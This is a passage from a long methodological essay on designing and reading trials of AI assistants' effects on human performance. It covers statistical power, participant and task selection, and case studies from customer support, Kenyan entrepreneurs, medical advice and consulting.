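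Research on people and computers shows some evidence of the same pattern. *Statistical Reliability of 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (Groß, 2020) analyzed 431 statistical tests from security studies. Tests with lower power tended to show larger effects, and almost no study was large enough to detect small effects reliably. Extrapolating the trend to studies with full power gave an average effect of only 0.26. Some of this trend may have a harmless explanation, since researchers who expect a large effect can sensibly recruit fewer people. But that can't easily explain why there were so many more significant results than the studies' power would predict.

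I don't think dividing a published result by the exaggeration ratio reliably corrects it, because the ratio depends on a guess about the true effect, which the study was supposed to estimate.

Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, notes that Gelman has since described these calculations as mainly rhetorical and not a method to use in practice. They are still a good reason to distrust a surprisingly large effect from a small trial.

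### Many tasks from few people

Recruiting is expensive, so researchers often collect several results from each participant. How much this helps depends on how similar one person's results are to each other.

Suppose a trial gives each doctor either AI advice or none, and each doctor decides on *m* cases. Careful doctors will tend to do well on all their cases, so their fifth decision reveals less than a new doctor's first. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation that comes from differences between doctors. The number of decisions the trial needs goes up by a factor called the design effect:

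design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With five cases per doctor and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1.8. A trial that needed 400 independent decisions would now need 720, from 144 doctors. That is fewer than the 400 doctors needed if each decided one case, but more than the 80 that dividing 400 by five would suggest.

Giving each participant more tasks soon adds little information. Twelve people who each do 100 tasks produce 1,200 results, but if the correlation between results from the same person (ρ) is 0.2, the design effect is 20.8 and those results are worth only about 58 independent ones. The equivalent number of independent results can never exceed 12 / 0.2, or 60, however many tasks the 12 people do.

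If each person does some tasks with the assistant and some without, steady differences in skill cancel out, and this limit no longer applies. But people also differ in how much the assistant *helps* them, and tasks differ in how much it helps with them. The tasks are a second sample, drawn from all the tasks the researchers might have chosen. When *k* people all do the same *m* tasks, the standard error of the average saving is roughly:

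√(σ<sub>people</sub>²/*k* + σ<sub>tasks</sub>²/*m* + σ<sub>rest</sub>²/(*km*))

The first two terms measure how much the saving varies between people and between tasks, and the third covers everything else. Suppose these standard deviations are 10, 8 and 20 minutes, and the researchers can collect 500 results.

| People | Tasks each | Standard error of the average saving |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 4.6 min |
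| 25 | 20 | 2.8 min |
| 100 | 5 | 3.8 min |
| 500 | 1 | 8.1 min |

Five people doing 100 tasks give a poor estimate, and more tasks would barely improve it, because the first term alone contributes 10/√5, or 4.5 minutes. The study with 500 people gives an even worse estimate, because its single task might suit the assistant unusually well or badly.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a study close to the first row. Five people tried to reproduce the results of 20 scientific papers, sometimes with AI agents and sometimes by hand. The agents sped up the work by a statistically significant amount, but the researchers acknowledge that the small sample limits how well they can generalize to other people, papers and fields. METR's early-2025 trial had 246 tasks but only 16 developers, so its main limitation is also the number of people.

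An experiment on AI advice for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had the opposite limitation. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed decisions by 228 critical care physicians, all about the same six patient cases. The analysis correctly treated both physicians and cases as sources of random variation, but six is a small sample of difficult sepsis cases, however many physicians review them.

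How many participants a study needs depends on whom its claims are about. A manager who only wants to know whether an assistant helps a team of five analysts can learn a lot by giving those five many tasks, but a vendor who wants to make claims about analysts in general needs to test more analysts.

### Differences between subgroups

Buyers often want to know whether an assistant helps novices more than experts. Testing this takes far more participants than measuring the average effect. If half the participants are novices, the researchers estimate each subgroup's effect from half the data, which doubles its variance. The variance of the difference between the two effects is the sum of their variances, or four times the variance of the overall effect. Kelly and colleagues therefore advise planning for about four times the sample.

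Detecting a difference between subgroups takes about four times as many participants as detecting an average effect of the same size. Detecting an average effect of 0.4 standard deviations takes about 200 people in total, and detecting a difference of 0.4 between novices and experts takes about 790. If the difference is 0.2, it takes more than 3,100. Most trials of assistants are much smaller than this, so a trial that reports "no difference between novices and experts" usually had little chance of detecting one.

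### Choosing the smallest effect of interest

The effect size is an input to the sample-size formula, and the best choice is the smallest effect that would change the decision.

Suppose a license costs $30 a month and an hour of a worker's time costs $40. The assistant pays for itself if it saves 45 minutes a month. For someone who writes 15 reports a month, that is 3 minutes per report. With a standard deviation of 15 minutes, the smallest effect of interest is 0.2 standard deviations, and a two-group trial needs 393 people per group. A firm with 50 employees can't run that trial, but it could use a within-subjects design, look for evidence from elsewhere, or buy a few licenses and accept the uncertainty.

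Working in minutes and dollars also makes bad assumptions easier to notice. In *PowerMeter*, Martius, Struck and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers in human-computer interaction usually think in raw units, but most power-analysis software expects standardized ones. They gave 60 computer science students a sample-size problem. Of the 29 who used the program G*Power, only 14 entered all the checked settings correctly. The students who asked ChatGPT, then running the older GPT-4o, got nearly all those settings right, but ChatGPT often defaulted to an effect size of 0.5 and justified that choice afterwards.

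When researchers have no decision to work from, they often look at what others in their field have found. Ortloff, Martius and colleagues (2025), in *Small, Medium, Large?*, made this easier for CHI. They identified 1,692 papers from 2019 to 2023 that reported statistical tests and used GPT-4o to extract the numbers. Only 599 of the papers had usable effect sizes. In a check against 25 papers the researchers had read themselves, the model missed about a third of the relevant effect sizes but reported none that weren't there. They divided the effects into thirds and took the middle value of each third as "small", "medium" and "large".

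| Label | Cohen's rule of thumb (*d*) | CHI, separate groups (*d*) | CHI, within subjects (*d*) | People per group for the separate-groups effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 325 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 82 |
| Large | 0.8 | 1.09 | 1.38 | 14 |

The median CHI study with separate groups had 50 participants. Split evenly, a study of that size had about a one-in-three chance of detecting the medium effect of 0.44. That is probably optimistic, because the published effects are likely to be inflated. Ortloff and colleagues found that smaller studies tended to report larger effects, and they recommend treating their figures only as a starting point. The figures also describe what researchers have published, which may have little to do with what matters to a hospital or an employer.

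Before starting their sepsis experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues set a target of 250 physicians. They calculated that this number would give more than 80% power to detect an odds ratio of 1.8 in at least one group, at an alpha of 5% and with intraclass correlations from 0.1 to 0.4. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an odds ratio of 1.8 means, for example, a rise in the success rate from 47% to about 62%.

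Stating all this in advance is good practice and lets readers check the reasoning. But the team took its effect size from its own earlier work, and an improvement smaller than 15 points would surely matter to sepsis patients. In the trial, physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose an optimal one 56% of the time, compared with 47% for physicians without advice. The odds ratio was 1.69, just below the planned 1.8. After correction for multiple comparisons, the p-value was 0.077, so the trial neither established a benefit over unaided physicians nor ruled one out.

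Gelman and Carlin warn against choosing an effect size based on earlier results, which are often exaggerated, or on the smallest effect that matters, which may be larger than the true effect. I find the second objection less worrying for a buyer.

The firm loses very little by failing to detect a true saving below the break-even point. The danger is that a trial of that size might produce a significant result by luck and greatly overstate the saving.

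### Reading a null result

When a result isn't significant, the confidence interval usually shows whether the assistant makes no important difference or the trial was too small to tell. The imaginary trial's interval, from 7 minutes saved to 1 minute lost, extends well past the 3-minute saving that would justify the purchase. If it had run from 1 minute saved to 1 minute lost, the firm could have concluded that the assistant wasn't worth buying.

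To show that an effect is negligible, researchers can plan an equivalence test, as Kelly and colleagues suggest considering. The researchers choose a margin beforehand, such as 3 minutes either way, and claim equivalence only if the whole 95% interval falls inside it. If the assistant truly makes no difference, they need about 526 people per group for an 80% chance of showing equivalence, which is more than they would need to detect a 3-minute effect.

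Null results from small studies can be especially misleading in safety research, where "no evidence of uplift" sounds reassuring. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies of whether AI helps people with tasks relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One, a 2025 Anthropic laboratory study, found no evidence of uplift among eight participants. Two groups of four can reliably detect only effects of about 2.4 standard deviations or larger, so that finding alone offers little reassurance.

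The largest laboratory trial of this kind is much more informative, but easy to misread. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked on five laboratory tasks over eight weeks without human guidance. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group anyone was in. The main outcome, fixed in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

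Four people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. There were only nine successes in total, and three more in the AI group would have reversed the direction of the result, raising the ratio to 1.38.

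The trial was this uncertain because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. For those rates, about 75 people per group gives 90% power in a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement. Experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%, which would have required about 116 per group. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds at the internet group's actual success rate, and they describe the trial as underpowered.

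Power calculations after a null result have a bad reputation because researchers often use them as an excuse. A calculation based on the observed effect adds nothing to the p-value. Hong and colleagues avoided this mistake by updating only the control group's success rate and calculating power for an effect size they had chosen separately.

The trial's interval runs from roughly 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. That is strong evidence against the 22-point gain the researchers had planned for and the 15-point gain the forecasters expected. But it doesn't exclude a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, which is a gain of 6.6 points. Whether the trial found "no large effect" therefore depends on whether the reader measures the effect as a difference in success rates or as a ratio.

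Other results hint at a modest benefit. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, with the largest gap at 68.8% to 55.3% (p = 0.059). It was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but this is weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would give, because the same people appear at every step and must pass the earlier steps to reach the later ones. Pooling all five tasks in a statistical model gave an estimate that AI would multiply success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that model after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate is better treated as a reason for another trial than as a finding.

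In a post for METR, one of the trial's authors argues that the result was still valuable because it surprised most experts and established how well novices do without AI. Researchers can now plan the next trial with a realistic base rate. A trial would need about 350 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. The original trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. A larger one would cost more, though probably not in proportion, because most of the costs are fixed. Hong and colleagues suggest running larger pilot studies and giving participants more time, which could raise the success rate enough to make a smaller trial worthwhile.

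## Who takes part: novices, experts and skill with AI

A larger version of the biology trial would estimate the models' effect more precisely, but only for novices. The same models might help trained biologists much more or much less.

### What "experience" can mean

Studies often divide participants into novices and experts, but those labels can cover several traits. Subject skill is knowledge of the field, such as tax law. AI skill is the ability to ask an assistant for the right thing, spot bad answers and use the good ones. Familiarity is knowledge of the particular work, such as one client's accounts. A tax lawyer in her first week at a new firm might have plenty of subject skill but no AI skill and no familiarity with the firm's clients.

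People with little skill in a subject have the most to gain from an assistant's knowledge, but they are also the worst at noticing when the assistant is wrong. This is especially worrying when people supervise AI on work they couldn't do themselves.

Skill with AI usually increases the benefit of an assistant. People without that skill can do worse with an assistant than without one, for example by trusting a fluent wrong answer. Familiarity with a project can remove the benefit, as it may have for the developers METR studied, but it can also help, because someone who knows the project well can give the assistant facts it lacks.

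These traits tend to go together, which makes results hard to interpret. Suppose an assistant saves the following number of minutes per report, with a minus sign for time lost.

| | Little AI skill | Good AI skill |
|---|---|---|
| Novice in the subject | 4 | 16 |
| Veteran in the subject | −6 | 6 |

If 80% of the novices and 20% of the veterans are skilled with AI, novices save 13.6 minutes on average and veterans lose 3.6. Researchers who recorded only years of experience would find a gap of 17.2 minutes and might conclude that the assistant is no use to veterans. But the gap is only 10 minutes between novices and veterans who are equally skilled with AI. If training can make veterans skilled with AI, they might save time instead of losing it.

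The overall average obscures even more, because it depends on the mix of novices and veterans. With equal numbers of each, the study finds an average saving of 5 minutes per report. A firm where 90% of the staff are veterans would lose about 2 minutes per report with the same assistant.

### Customer support: the weakest gain most

The best-known evidence that beginners gain most comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a business software company. The company introduced an AI assistant mainly in the fall of 2020 and the following winter. The assistant ran on GPT-3, a language model many generations behind today's, and suggested replies that agents could send, edit or ignore.

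Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents resolved about 30% more, while the most skilled and experienced became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents with two months in the job who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months who worked without it.

The assistant's training probably explains much of this. The developers trained it on the company's past chats and gave extra weight to those of top performers. Beginners and top performers alike therefore got suggestions based on what the top performers already did.

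Managers chose who got the assistant and when, so this was not a randomized trial. The agents they chose were already resolving 2.0 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for agents who never got it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues dealt with this by comparing agents with their own earlier performance and allowing for their growing experience, which lowered the estimated gain from 24% to 15%. The study also can't separate skill in technical support from familiarity with this company's products, because new agents have less of both.

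A more recent study, *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), did randomize access. In a four-week trial in early 2024 at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, a random 49% of 5,940 customer service agents got an assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. The trial covered about 2.6 million chats. Access to the assistant raised the average customer rating by 0.042 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

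That small average concealed large differences. Ni and colleagues divided the agents into fifths according to their ratings before the trial.

| Agents' earlier ratings | Change in rating | Change in chat length | Customers returning with the same problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | +0.81 | −5.9% | No significant change |
| Second fifth | +0.19 | No significant change | No significant change |
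| Third fifth | +0.08 | −2.3% | No significant change |
| Fourth fifth | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |
| Highest fifth | −0.28 | No significant change | +0.9 percentage points |

Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted the best agents' routines. Agents at Alibaba handle several chats at once, and when the best ones used the assistant, they spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly. The researchers found little sign that these agents trusted the assistant too much, since they used it in only 18% of chats, compared with 39% for the lowest fifth of agents.

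The direction of this pattern is easier to believe than its size. If the lowest fifth used the assistant in 39% of chats, a gain of 0.81 points across all their chats implies a gain of about 2.1 points in the chats where they used it, on a scale that only runs from 1 to 5. Regression to the mean can exaggerate differences like this, because some agents land in the lowest fifth through bad luck and would improve anyway, and some land in the highest fifth through good luck and would slip back.

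Comparing each fifth with control agents from the same fifth removes this problem, but comparing ratings before and after does not. In the before-and-after comparison that Ni and colleagues offer as supporting evidence, ratings rose in the lower four fifths and fell in the highest, which is roughly what luck would produce. Their main estimates use the randomized control group, but effects this large need another trial to confirm them.

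All the agents in the trial had been in the job less than a year, and most for four or five months. The "top performers" were therefore talented newcomers, and the trial provides no direct evidence about agents with ten years' experience.

### Kenyan entrepreneurs: the weakest lose

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) found the opposite pattern in Kenya. They recruited 640 small-business owners through Facebook advertisements and randomly gave about half of them an AI business adviser that ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and answered questions over WhatsApp. The control group got guides to running a small business, so that both groups received some help. The guides had little effect, and only one participant mentioned theirs when describing changes to their business.

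The researchers did not detect an average effect on revenues and profits. They had planned in advance to compare owners whose businesses were performing above the median before the trial with those whose businesses were below it. In the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the adviser made low performers do nearly 10% worse, while high performers may have gained more than 15%. If half the owners lose 10% and half gain 15%, the average gain is 2.5%, which is very hard to detect when small businesses' profits vary so much.

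The loss for low performers is better established than the gain for high performers. In the working paper, the low performers' result was −0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.15 to −0.03). The high performers' result was +0.19, but its interval included zero (−0.02 to 0.38).

Otis and colleagues looked for an explanation in more than 4,800 messages. Low and high performers asked similar questions and got similar advice, about two dozen suggestions per owner, but they followed different suggestions. With the adviser, low performers were about 12 percentage points more likely to mention advertising or cutting prices, compared with 39% in the control group. A shop that cuts its prices loses money if it doesn't sell more. High performers tended to pick suggestions that suited their business, such as finding another source of power during blackouts.

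The researchers did this text analysis after seeing the main results, so the explanation is less certain than the difference. Past business performance is also a mixed measure, because it may reflect business judgment, knowledge of local customers, spare cash to try things, or luck.

### Why the results point in opposite directions

*Verified, not generated* (2026), a paper about AI study materials, offers one explanation for the contrast: AI narrows the gap between people when it supplies expertise that weaker users lack or when its output is reliably good, and widens the gap when users have to decide for themselves what to accept. A support agent gets one or two suggested replies based on what has worked before, whereas a Kenyan shopkeeper gets 24 ideas of mixed quality and has to choose among them.

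This fits the two main examples, but letting users choose can't be the whole explanation. Alibaba's agents were also free to ignore the assistant, and the weakest agents still gained the most. Bad choices probably do less harm at Alibaba than in a shop, because company rules limit what an agent can offer a customer, while no similar rule stops a shopkeeper from cutting prices too far.

The effect of AI also depends on how a company divides the work between people and AI. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 3,144 customers to 40 sales agents, with or without help from a chatbot. The chatbot filtered out uninterested customers and left the agents with the harder cases, which slowed the less skilled agents. The review concludes that beginners benefit when AI assists them during the task, and experts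 benefit when it takes over the routine part. That rule is plausible, but the experiment had only 40 agents, and Alibaba's trial suggests that help during the task can harm some of the best workers.

A buyer therefore can't assume that AI helps either the weakest or the strongest users most. The safest prediction comes from a study where the assistant, the work and the consequences of following bad advice are similar to the buyer's own.

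### Measuring skill with AI

Researchers often measure AI skill by asking how often people use chatbots, which is easy but crude. Someone can use a chatbot every day to write birthday messages without learning to check a legal citation. In the Kenya study, previous use of ChatGPT made no detectable difference to the results. This might mean that AI skill didn't matter, or that having used ChatGPT is a poor measure of it.

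Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, tried to measure skill with AI directly. They ran a randomized experiment in which people taught themselves a technical subject with either a language model or traditional resources. Access to the model improved performance on average. The researchers could predict who gained from people's "AI interaction competence", meaning their ability to get useful output from a model, filter it and check it, but not from their grades or prior knowledge. People with high competence gained far more than average, while those with low competence gained only slightly or did worse.

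Training people in AI skill may spread the gains, but the experiment didn't test this, because the researchers randomized access to AI and not competence. People who are good at checking a chatbot's answers may also be more patient or better readers, and a short course wouldn't necessarily teach those qualities. In the same experiment, giving people conceptual maps of the subject made their results less unequal, so a better-structured task may partly substitute for skill.

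Participants' skill with AI also changes during a study. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected a complete novice to gain little at first and perhaps a lot after six months of practice. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people adapt to it.

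### Members of the public with medical questions

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) give the clearest demonstration that a capable model may not make its users capable. They recruited 1,298 British adults through Prolific, a company that finds paid participants for online research. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors and imagined being the patient. In one scenario, a student develops a sudden, terrible headache at the cinema.

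Participants had to name the conditions they thought relevant and choose a course of action on a five-point scale, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web search. The study ran from August to October 2024, so the models are now old.

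The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, which let them see how often a relevant condition appeared at each stage between the model and the user's answer.

| A relevant condition appeared in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer when given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model's conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
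| The user's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The control group was better at naming a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times those of people using the models. If people with the models succeeded a third of the time, the control group would have succeeded about 47% of the time. The models alone chose the right course of action 56% of the time on average, but users of every model did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

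Part of the failure happened before the models gave any advice. Bean and colleagues examined 30 of the conversations, and in 16 the user's first message left out important information. The user mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. A patient who doesn't know that a stiff neck matters has no reason to mention it, so more skill with AI would only partly solve this. An assistant could ask about such symptoms, as doctors do.

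The models made mistakes too. Two users described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, users often left it out of their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in users' final lists, 39% were correct, so users did only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. The Kenyan low performers had similar trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones.

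Newer models may well do better, particularly if they ask more questions. Bean and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound on performance but say it is unclear whether better medical knowledge will help real users. The scenarios differ from real illness in ways that could bias the results in either direction. Participants paid £2.25 to imagine having a headache may not try very hard, but they get a written list of symptoms, which real patients lack.

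### Doctors with GPT-4

People who know a subject should be better at choosing among a model's suggestions, but two early trials with American doctors gave mixed results. Both used GPT-4 in late 2023 or early 2024, so they are now useful mainly for what they show about how doctors work with a model.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases with their usual resources alone or with GPT-4 as well. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the reasoning as well as the diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with an interval from −4 to 8. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that this interval excludes a large benefit but not a modest one.

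GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, but this score also depended on human skill. The researchers had refined their prompt over several attempts, whereas the doctors had to work out how to use the chatbot. The score therefore doesn't prove that doctors hold the model back, though people often cite it as proof. The comparison was also imprecise because the researchers ran GPT-4 only three times on six cases. They estimated its advantage over doctors without GPT-4 at 16 points, with an interval from 2 to 30.

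Poor AI skill might explain why the doctors did no better with GPT-4. Those who used it more than once a month gained 5 points from access (interval −7 to 16), and those who used it less lost half a point (−8 to 7), but the trial was far too small to tell whether the groups differed. The doctors may instead have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, though nobody tested either explanation in this trial.

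The other trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, tested 92 doctors on managing patients' care, such as choosing tests and treatments. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and those without scored 35.7%. The estimated difference was 6.5 points, with an interval from 2.7 to 10.2. Doctors with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, almost the same as doctors using it. Longer answers tended to score higher, and after adjusting for length, the researchers estimated the benefit at 3.7 points.

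These trials conflict less than they first appear to. The estimated benefits were about 0.1 standard deviations for diagnosis and 0.4 for patient care, and the intervals overlap. Neither group of doctors had much practice with GPT-4. Only 42% in the diagnosis trial and 54% in the patient care trial used it more than once a month. The task may explain some of the difference in benefit. A doctor who has settled on the wrong diagnosis may resist correction, but can easily add a sensible test or precaution that GPT-4 suggests.

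### Students, paid panels and simulated users

The people a study is about are often expensive or impossible to recruit. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues about using law students in a study of legal work because lawyers' time costs too much. Researchers who study misuse can't recruit real criminals, so they also use substitutes. This is reasonable if the substitutes respond to the assistant as the real users would.

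Students usually have less subject skill than professionals and know almost nothing about a particular workplace, though they may well have more AI skill. Studying them can therefore give a misleading estimate of how much an assistant helps professionals. In the customer-support data, a study of beginners alone would have found a gain of about 30%, twice the average for the whole group and far above the gain for veterans. No standard correction exists, because the error can also go the other way. In Kenya, the weaker participants did worse with AI, so a study of them alone would have been too pessimistic.

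Trainees are closer to the real users, but studies still need to check whether AI helps them as much as it helps experts. About half of Goh and colleagues' participants were residents, doctors still in specialist training. GPT-4 improved the residents' scores by an estimated 3 points, compared with half a point for fully trained doctors. The residents' confidence interval ran from −6 to 11, so the trial can't show whether they are good substitutes for fully trained doctors.

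Crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for small payments, and members of paid panels like Prolific's can be good participants in a study of the general public. Bean and colleagues matched their groups to the British population on demographic characteristics. But matching on age and sex doesn't ensure typical skill with AI, and people who complete online studies for money are probably more comfortable with computers than average. No patients took part in the trial, so it could not measure how well the panel's behavior predicts what patients do.

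Panel members may also get a chatbot to write their answers. This is ordinary contamination in the control group, but in the group testing an assistant it can make the assistant look much better than it is. Suppose real users name a relevant condition 25% of the time, but a fifth of the panel paste the whole scenario into a chatbot that is right 95% of the time. The measured success rate will be 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 95%, or 39%. In Bean and colleagues' trial, the people using the models scored below 34.5%, which offers a little reassurance because it suggests that at most about a third of them can have done this.

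Researchers can make pasting harder by showing the scenario as an image or reading it aloud, though neither method stops someone with a phone.

Simulated users are the cheapest substitute for real ones, and Bean and colleagues measured how closely the two match. They ran 300 conversations in which one language model played the patient and consulted another. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, compared with less than 35% for people. They chose the right course of action 57% of the time, compared with about 43% for people.

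The error varied between scenarios, which makes it harder to correct than a constant one. In scenarios where simulated users scored 10 points higher on choosing the course of action, people scored only 2 to 3 points higher. For naming conditions, the simulation had no detectable predictive value. The simulated users were also far too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or none did.

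Exam questions were no better as a substitute. Some models scored above 80% on licensing-exam questions about the same conditions while their users scored below 20%.

These results apply to one way of simulating patients with 2024 models. A newer model might imitate a vague or forgetful patient much better, especially if researchers base the simulation on real conversations. Researchers could test this by running the simulation alongside a human study and comparing the results scenario by scenario. Until then, simulated users are useful for finding obvious faults before a trial but are poor evidence that an assistant helps people.

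### Choosing participants and wording the claim

Researchers should recruit from the people who will use the assistant, including those who are bad at using it. Excluding people who fail a chatbot test makes sense if the employer will also give the assistant only to those who pass. Otherwise it removes the people most likely to be harmed. Before random assignment, researchers can give everyone a short subject test and a practice task with a different assistant, and ask how long they have done the specific work being studied. Measuring AI skill afterwards is risky because using the assistant during the study may have changed that skill.

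Participants should get as much training as real users will. If a hospital plans to give its doctors only a login and a two-page guide, a trial with a full day of coaching will probably overstate the benefit. A safety researcher who wants to know what people could do after months of practice should coach participants or recruit people who already have that practice. The control group needs comparable training with its own tools, or the result will combine the effects of the assistant and the training.

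Stratified randomization means randomizing separately within groups, such as beginners and veterans, so that chance doesn't put most of one group on one side of the trial. Otis and colleagues stratified by earlier business performance. Comparing how much each group benefits still requires a much larger sample. In most trials, researchers should therefore choose one or two traits in advance and report each group's effect with its confidence interval, even when the interval is wide. Readers can then weight the group effects by the mix of people in their own workplace.

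The claim should say what kind of people took part. Alibaba's trial supports a claim that the assistant improved ratings for low-rated agents in their first year, but not that it improves customer service for everyone. Anyone making the broader claim needs to recruit experienced agents too, and report the results for the best of them.

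## Which tasks are set and which results are counted

Researchers choose who takes part in a study, what tasks they do, and which results to measure. Changing either the tasks or the measures can change the finding from benefit to harm, even with the same people and the same assistant.

### Consultants inside and outside the frontier

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) report a 2023 experiment on 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and brief training in writing prompts.

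About half the consultants did 18 tasks related to inventing a shoe and bringing it to market, such as brainstorming ideas and drafting a press release. The others used figures and interviews to solve a business problem that had a correct answer. The researchers had tried out both sets of tasks beforehand and revised them several times so that GPT-4 would do the shoe tasks well from simple prompts but need a person's guidance on the business problem. They call the boundary between these two kinds of task a "jagged frontier", because two tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it.

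| Average result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality (1–10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe tasks: time | 84 min | 61 min | 65 min |
| Business problem: correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Business problem: rated coherence | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Business problem: time | 38 min | 31 min | 26 min |

On the shoe tasks, consultants with GPT-4 did better by every measure. On the business problem, only 65% of them got the right answer, compared with 84% of those without AI. (The paper calls this "19% less likely", but it is a fall of 19 percentage points, or 22%.)

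A study that measured only speed would have missed this, since GPT-4 cut the average time by about a quarter on both sets of tasks. Ratings of the recommendations' coherence would have been even more misleading, because GPT-4 raised them, even for wrong answers, while lowering the share of correct answers. The consultants with training did worst on the business problem, though the difference between 60% and 71% could be chance (p ≈ 0.07).

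The experiment shows that GPT-4 helped with some consulting work and harmed other work. It can't show how common each kind was, because the researchers designed the business problem so that GPT-4 would struggle with it. It is also weak evidence of where the line between the two falls today, because the consultants used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, and current models would probably solve the problem.

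The type of task still mattered in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), a later experiment on consultants, data analysts and managers. Participants earned more for good work, so their earnings per minute reflected both speed and quality. AI raised these earnings by $1.58 on most tasks but by only $0.34 on "agentic" ones, which involve working through several steps with other software. The $0.34 gain was not statistically significant, and the difference between the two gains was barely significant (p = 0.043).

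### Should the AI do the job alone?

Pooling many experiments reduces the influence of any one team's choice of tasks, but it doesn't help if most teams choose similar tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the AI systems were simpler than today's chatbots. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI.

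People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. But they did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

In one team's results, people alone identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. The AI helped people with both tasks, but the AI alone was more accurate on the hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than an AI at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule it.

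An employer who must keep a person in charge, for legal or safety reasons, needs to know how people using the AI compare with people working alone. An employer who could hand the whole job to the AI should also find out how well it does by itself.

The overall average depended heavily on which tasks researchers chose. When people picked from a fixed set of options with AI, they did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.27 standard deviations. When they created something, such as a text or an image, they did better by 0.19, though the interval (−0.09 to 0.48) includes zero. About 85% of the results came from decision tasks and about 10% from creative tasks. With equal numbers of each, the average would have been about −0.04 instead of −0.23. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks may not represent how people use AI in practice.

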